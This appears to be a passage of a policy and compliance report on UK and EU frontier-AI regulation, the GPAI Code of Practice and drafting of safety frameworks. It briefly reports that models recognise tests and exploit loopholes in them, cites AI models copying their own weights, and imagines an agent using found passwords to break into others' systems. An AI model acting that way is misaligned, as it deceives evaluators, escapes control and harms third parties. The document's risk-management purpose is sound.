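The government has proposed a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update rules from 2018 that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. As first introduced, the bill required the organisations it covers to report a serious incident within 24 hours and provide a fuller account within 72. It also allowed regulators to designate important suppliers of those organisations and bring them under the rules.

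In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how to extend the bill to "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others can learn from them. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

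Smith (2026) describes the clause as much broader in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She writes that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests and penalise those that refuse. She objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

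These accounts are compatible because a clause can give ministers wide powers that they plan to use narrowly at first. What a developer must do will depend on the secondary legislation. Smith explains that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. If an electricity network relied on the London developer's agent to schedule repairs, regulators could have powers over the developer that AISI lacks. If only hobbyists used the agent, the bill would probably not cover the developer, however dangerous the model was.

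The clause therefore overlaps with the recommendations of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee but does not satisfy them. The committee had said in October, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that it would assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it heard. Its report came out a month after the amendment and still listed model access and incident reporting as gaps.

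Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has accepted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. The article, dated 2 December, still described it as a bill. Neither Smith's account nor the government's suggests that signing the Seoul commitments or a testing agreement would change how a developer is treated. A company that already works with AISI should still find an inspection less disruptive, and it will have practical experience to offer when ministers consult on the details.

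### International agreement first

When asked on 30 November about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before the UK legislates further. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November.

Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the Prime Minister's evidence to MPs, including four principles for the agreement:

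- humans can control AI at every level, and can tell when it is going wrong;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, check how developers manage risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The second and third principles address largely the same issues as the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and verification. The government and the committee therefore disagree mostly about the order of events. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed the principles but asked whether the laboratories would follow them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

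An international agreement would fit the industry better than a national law, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But it would take time, because the summit is almost a year away and an agreement would not normally bind companies until each country put it into national law. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit. He read MPs a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The government has set no timetable for a domestic bill.

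### Could a law cost Britain access to new models?

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models" if it had legislated alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and argued that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, also reports his view that dealing with the risks is not as easy as passing a law.

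British customers' access to new models is at stake, and so is AISI's access to test them before release. Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American systems. This fear has some basis, because that access does not appear secure. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI, which was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

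The same fact supports the committee. Voluntary cooperation is a weak foundation for public safety if AISI can lose its access because a developer or a foreign government dislikes British policy. Developers have also withheld access when no law had provoked them. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which an earlier committee of MPs said that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Companies had endorsed such tests at Bletchley Park only months earlier.

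The evidence on customers' access is limited. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK has no AI safety statute, so such a law cannot explain the delays there. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would have affected about 4% of releases.

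Reynolds could fairly reply that Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. A company may accept costly rules to reach the EU's 450 million people but not the UK's 70 million. But a developer would have little reason to leave the British market over a duty to report serious incidents, especially if it already reports them to the AI Office. Having to wait for AISI's approval before each release would give it a stronger reason to launch elsewhere first. Reynolds' argument is therefore reasonable against compulsory testing before release, but weak against most of the committee's other recommendations. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

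The UK government has also undermined its own argument. If Smith is right about the clause in the cyber bill, ministers have asked Parliament for power to inspect foreign developers and require tests, while warning that such requirements could drive those developers away. They may believe that a reserve power is less alarming than an immediate duty, but they have not yet explained why.

### Do voluntary commitments delay legislation?

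Critics of voluntary commitments argue that they let companies appear responsible while governments put off binding rules. Supporters reply that legislators need to see which practices work before making them compulsory. The three completed cases suggest that voluntary rules help legislators decide what to put in legislation. The device code gave Parliament a tested list of practices to choose from, and its modest results showed that a list alone was not enough. The first disinformation code failed partly because nobody could measure compliance, and the version the EU later brought under the DSA included reporting requirements and audits.

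The cases also show the drawbacks of waiting to make rules mandatory. Manufacturers could lawfully sell devices with shared default passwords in Britain for five and a half years after the government had told them to stop. The voluntary code probably caused some of this delay, because ministers had said they wanted to give the market a chance first, but no one can know whether Parliament would have acted sooner without it. Companies can also use the time to reduce their commitments, as Google did before the audits began.

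The UK has no law on frontier AI partly because of the dispute over copyright, a change of prime minister and the wish to stay close to the United States. Voluntary commitments are not the main reason, but AISI's voluntary access to models has become an argument against legislation, because ministers now have access they could lose. In 2024, Kyle treated the testing agreements as a draft of the future law, but in 2026 Reynolds treats pre-release access as a reason not to make testing compulsory.

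A voluntary scheme is less likely to cause this kind of delay if the government says at the outset what would make it legislate, and then measures whether companies comply. Britain did both for connected devices, though slowly. The Seoul commitments have no agreed measure of success, and the British government set no date after which it would replace them with law.

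## Using a voluntary framework to prepare for mandatory rules

A company that has kept the Seoul commitments has a head start on Article 55 of the AI Act. It can find out what it still lacks in five steps:

1. List every safety promise the company has made, with its exact wording and every place it appears.
2. Match each promise to the legal duty it most resembles in each market where the company sells.
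3. Mark each match as full, partial or missing.
4. Give each gap an owner, a deadline and a document that will prove the company has closed it.
5. Correct any promise the company does not keep, before its next release.

### Matching the Seoul commitments to EU law

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ten commitments of the GPAI Code's safety and security chapter. The table gives their numbers and matches them to the eight Seoul commitments. "Full" means a company that has kept the Seoul commitment should have little to add.

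| Seoul commitment | GPAI Code commitment | Duty in Article 55 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life | 2 (identify systemic risks) and 3 (analyse them) | Evaluate the model and assess systemic risks | Partial. The code names four risks to assess and sets standards for the tests |
| II. Set risk thresholds | 4 (decide whether risks are acceptable) | Assess systemic risks | Partial. The code adds measurable tiers and a safety margin |
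| III. Explain safety and security measures | 5 (safety measures) and 6 (security measures) | Reduce systemic risks and maintain cybersecurity | Partial. The code lists specific security measures |
| IV. Stop if no safeguard is enough | 4 | Reduce systemic risks | Full |
| V. Keep investing in risk management | 1 (adopt, apply and update a safety framework) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Partial. The code adds a review at least once a year |
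| VI. Assign roles and resources | 8 (allocate responsibility) | No separate duty | Partial. The code adds board-level oversight and a healthy risk culture |
| VII. Publish how the company keeps its commitments | 10 (keep records and publish summaries) | No duty to publish | Partial. The code adds records for the AI Office but calls for less publication |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | 3 and 7 | Evaluate the model | Partial. The code generally calls for outside evaluation, not just an explanation |
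| None | 7 (report on each model to the AI Office) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Missing |
| None | 9 (report serious incidents) | Report serious incidents | Missing |

The table leaves out Article 53, which needs a separate check. The European Commission provides a form that companies can use for the technical documentation that article requires.

### The largest gaps

A signatory to the code gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.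 The company may redact passages only if national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets.

The closest Seoul promise is part of commitment VII. In the text reproduced by AGORA, signatories should give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details they cannot publish. The fictional London developer's home government is British, so the developer could share all of these details with AISI without giving the AI Office anything.

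Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model already shown to be safe. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company that needs more time can delay a full report by up to 15 business days if it submits a shorter one immediately and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

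The code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the type of harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

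The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code refers to "business days" elsewhere but not here, so a company should assume that weekends count. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Suppose the London developer's agent corrupts the records of an online shop in Munich. The developer has five days to report the incident if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 if it is only serious damage to property. If the developer is unsure which deadline applies, it should use the shorter one, because the first report may leave gaps that later ones fill. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although a court could still use the facts in the report as evidence.

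Under the code's security provisions, a company should specify which attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. They must also include insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights.

Some developers express the same idea on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, uses level 3, which should prevent theft by most attackers. A company that has promised only "robust security" must replace that phrase with a list of specific measures. The code's measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and a review of access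 rights at least every six months. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. None of these requirements applies to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

A signatory must keep descriptions of its model, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and incident records for at least five, which is much longer than most software projects last. It also tracks its key decisions about risk. A court may order the company to disclose these documents, so staff should write down what they knew, what they decided and why, without overstating or understating the risks.

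The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk is the easiest to miss, because it can arise before the model exists. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will, and providers usually know before training starts how much computing power they will use. Under the code, the provider must then approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A provider that starts this work only when the model is finished may already have missed the deadline.

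### How close published frameworks come

Many signatories have no framework to adapt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published one, while 20 have signed the Seoul commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

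These scores do not measure compliance with the AI Act, which does not require AI developers to match the nuclear industry. The researchers also assessed what companies had written, not what they did. But three of their findings concern practices that the code covers too:

- **Thresholds.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The code calls for measurable risk tiers.
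- **Unknown risks.** Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.
- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The code does not insist on such a post, but a company can most easily show that it has allocated responsibility properly if an executive who does not run research or products monitors the risks.

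Even a good framework may have a limited effect on safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth in published frameworks as an expansion of industry commitments, but notes that most risk management is still voluntary. It also reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model. The code partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them.

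OpenAI shows how a company can adapt an existing framework to the code. In OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the company describes years of testing before release, work with outside experts and published reports on its major models. It says that a newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, builds on this work and explains how its practices align with the code. The framework serves as the public summary of the fuller version that signatories give the AI Office. It follows the code's structure closely, but some of its wording is looser:

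| Subject | GPAI Code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers for all four named risks | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | The company "may" seek outside input, including from independent evaluators |
| Six-monthly report on the most capable models | Not needed if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged | Not needed if its capabilities have not "materially" changed |
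| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Within the required deadlines" |

These differences do not prove that OpenAI departs from the code, because the full version may be more precise. The missing tiers for manipulation are the hardest to explain, since the code allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four it names. OpenAI says its approach to this risk is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be scientifically right, but OpenAI would still have to justify its approach to the AI Office as an alternative to the one in the code.

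### Companies that do not build frontier models

Most companies that sell or use AI have no duties under Article 55. Their main concern is the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the 2026 Omnibus postponed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
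- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original date was 2 August 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives machinery, toys and lifts as examples.

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause in AI regulation. The extra time the Omnibus gives companies helps only if they use it to prepare.

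The EU AI Pact was the Commission's first voluntary scheme to help companies prepare for the AI Act. More than 100 companies signed its pledges in September 2024. Their three core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing AI and working towards compliance with the Act, to identify which of their systems were likely to count as high-risk, and to teach their staff about AI. Companies could add other pledges, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The Commission invited companies to report on their progress after a year.

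**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An independent body can then certify the company. Rework, a software company, considers the standard suitable for audits of suppliers. A certificate may help a British company win a contract, even though no UK statute requires certification.

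Neither the Pact nor ISO/IEC 42001 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Pact cannot, because it is a set of promises with no technical specification that a product could meet. ISO/IEC 42001 contains detailed requirements, but it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. It also concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still sell a recruitment tool that discriminates against women. European standards bodies have been working on a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems.

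Suppose a company in Leeds sells software that ranks job applications, and an employer in Lyon uses it. If the Leeds company had signed the Pact, it should already have identified the software as high-risk. If it also followed ISO/IEC 42001, it would have a list of responsible staff and would regularly audit their work. By December 2027, it would also need to test the software's accuracy, check its training data for bias, design it so that people can oversee it, write the technical documentation and complete the Act's conformity assessment. The employer would have separate duties, including assigning trained people to oversee the software, keeping its logs for at least six months and telling workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it in the workplace.

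Neither company can rely on the signature of its underlying model's developer. OpenAI, for instance, tells customers that they are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations.

### Writing promises that the company can keep

The safest way to draft a framework is to separate firm commitments from aims, so that readers can tell what the company will always do from what it hopes to achieve. The firm commitments can then be specific enough to verify, which is a criterion in consumer law, while research goals remain flexible.

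| Original wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to rigorous independent testing" | It sounds firm, but nobody can say what would break it | "Before we release a model, an evaluator with no financial or management ties to us will test it for the four risks named in the GPAI Code" |
| "We will never release an unsafe model" | No developer can guarantee this | "We will not release a model in risk tier 2 until the safeguards listed for that tier have passed an outside test" |
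| "We will make AI agents safe for everyone" | It presents a research goal as a promise | "We aim to reduce how often agents act without permission, and will publish the measured rate every six months" |

Thresholds need the same precision. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the criticism that reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. It cites a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's template sets such a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company that copies this threshold should check whether its models have already passed it, because the code requires at least one tier that the model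 has not reached.

A company can also keep its aims and its legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says that its new framework covers specific regulatory obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Separating the two makes the legal duties easier to find, but it does not cancel a promise that the company moves to another document.

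The framework should also **name the company it binds**. "We" could mean a parent company in California, a subsidiary in Dublin or the whole group. OpenAI's framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its models with systemic risk in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing the risks there. The AI Office therefore knows whom to contact, but the rest of the group may still be exposed to legal claims. A parent company that publicly claims to control safety throughout the group could face the same argument as the mining company Vedanta, whatever its framework says about subsidiaries.

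Each promise then needs an owner and evidence that it was kept. In a report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed which teams forecast dangerous capabilities, research safeguards and monitor how people use its models. Internally, a company should name a single person for each promise. For the London developer's outside test, the owner could be the head of safety, and the evidence would be a signed report that identifies the exact version of the model. The head of product, who has the most to gain from releasing on time, would be a poor choice of owner.

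**Companies should publish changes before they take effect.** Under the Seoul text, companies explain changes in public updates, and under the code they keep a list of changes with reasons, dates and version numbers. Neither text requires companies to publish changes in advance. OpenAI promises to publish important changes to its framework within 30 days after making them, so the public could be reading a promise for up to a month after the company has dropped it. Announcing changes first avoids this and makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

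Finally, someone with access to the test records should compare the company's marketing with what it does. This review should cover subscription pages, sales presentations, public tender responses and investor documents, with particular attention to words such as "every", "independent" and "certified". A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can say so, but should not describe itself as "certified under the AI Act" on that basis.

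### Does this advice reward vague promises?

A critic could reply that the law makes vague promises safer for companies, since a promise to "consider external input as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to get an outside test before every release. If lawyers review every safety framework for legal risk, they may remove the specific promises that make it useful to the public.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They also note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise less unless it also requires a minimum level of detail. The audits of the EU's disinformation code also gave companies a reason to promise less.

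The AI Act reduces this incentive, because its duties do not depend on what a developer has promised. A framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" would be little help in preparing for those duties, because it would not describe a measure that anyone could assess. Large customers can also demand firm terms in their contracts. The objection is much stronger in the UK, which has no such duties, and only legislation could fully answer it.

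A company can still check whether a new draft is clearer or merely weaker by asking what the new wording allows that the old did not. Suppose the London developer replaces "an independent body tests every model" with "an independent body tests every model with systemic risk". It could now release smaller models without a test, so the promise is weaker, though the change may be sensible. The developer should say in its list of changes that the promise is weaker. If it instead keeps "every model" and adds who will do the testing and for which risks, the promise is clearer, and the developer loses only the option of calling a superficial check a test.

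### The London developer's next release

Suppose the London developer has learned from the untested release and plans to launch its next model on 15 March 2027. The last 90 days before launch begin on 15 December 2026. By then, the developer should already have notified the Commission of the model, because it will have known for months how much computing power the training would use.

| Days before release | What the developer does | Evidence it keeps |
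|---|---|---|
| 90 | Assigns an owner to each promise, checks that its EU representative is in place and opens a public call for evaluators | List of promises, notification to the Commission, text of the call |
| 60 | Closes the call, chooses an evaluator and arranges access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards | Contract and reasons for the choice |
| 55 to 28 | Has the evaluator test the model while its own staff run separate tests | All results, including failures |
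| 28 to 15 | Fixes faults and has the evaluator repeat the relevant tests | List of fixes and the new results |
| 14 | Approves the updated safety framework and publishes the changes | Approved version, with reasons for each change |
| 7 | Rehearses an incident and checks its marketing | Notes from the rehearsal and corrected pages |
| 1 | Decides whether to release the model | Minutes that record the reasons and any disagreement |
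| 0 | Gives the AI Office the model report and publishes a summary | Proof of submission |

The call for evaluators has to come first because it takes so long. The code suggests keeping the call open for 20 business days and allowing at least another 20 for most evaluations. With the Christmas holidays, these two stages take up about two-thirds of the 90 days. An evaluator can charge for its work, but one that earned most of its income from the developer would struggle to show that it was financially independent.

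The rehearsal could start with the developer learning on a Friday evening that its agent has permanently disabled a hospital's control systems. The developer would have until Sunday evening to send the first report, so it needs staff who can reach the right logs at the weekend and someone authorised to submit the report without waiting for a board meeting.

Now suppose that 35 days before release, the evaluator reports that the agent sometimes uses passwords it finds in a customer's files to enter other people's systems. The developer restricts the agent's access, but the evaluator needs until the end of March to repeat the tests. The developer could postpone the whole release or, if the evaluator has finished testing a version of the model that cannot operate computers, launch that version.

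Postponing the agent is the only choice that keeps all three promises. The developer could also change its framework and launch on time, and announcing the change before the release would prevent the website from misleading new customers about the test. But the bank's contract would still contain the original promise, and the code has no exception for a company that found an evaluator and then ran out of time. The developer would also be releasing an agent that it knew might break into strangers' computers, without outside confirmation that the fix worked.

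If the developer launches the rest of the model on 15 March, it must keep monitoring the model. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. It normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Adding the agent later would change what the model can do, so the developer would have to update its assessment and its report to the AI Office before launching the agent. Even if it never added the agent, it would normally have to send the AI Office an updated report by 15 September 2027.
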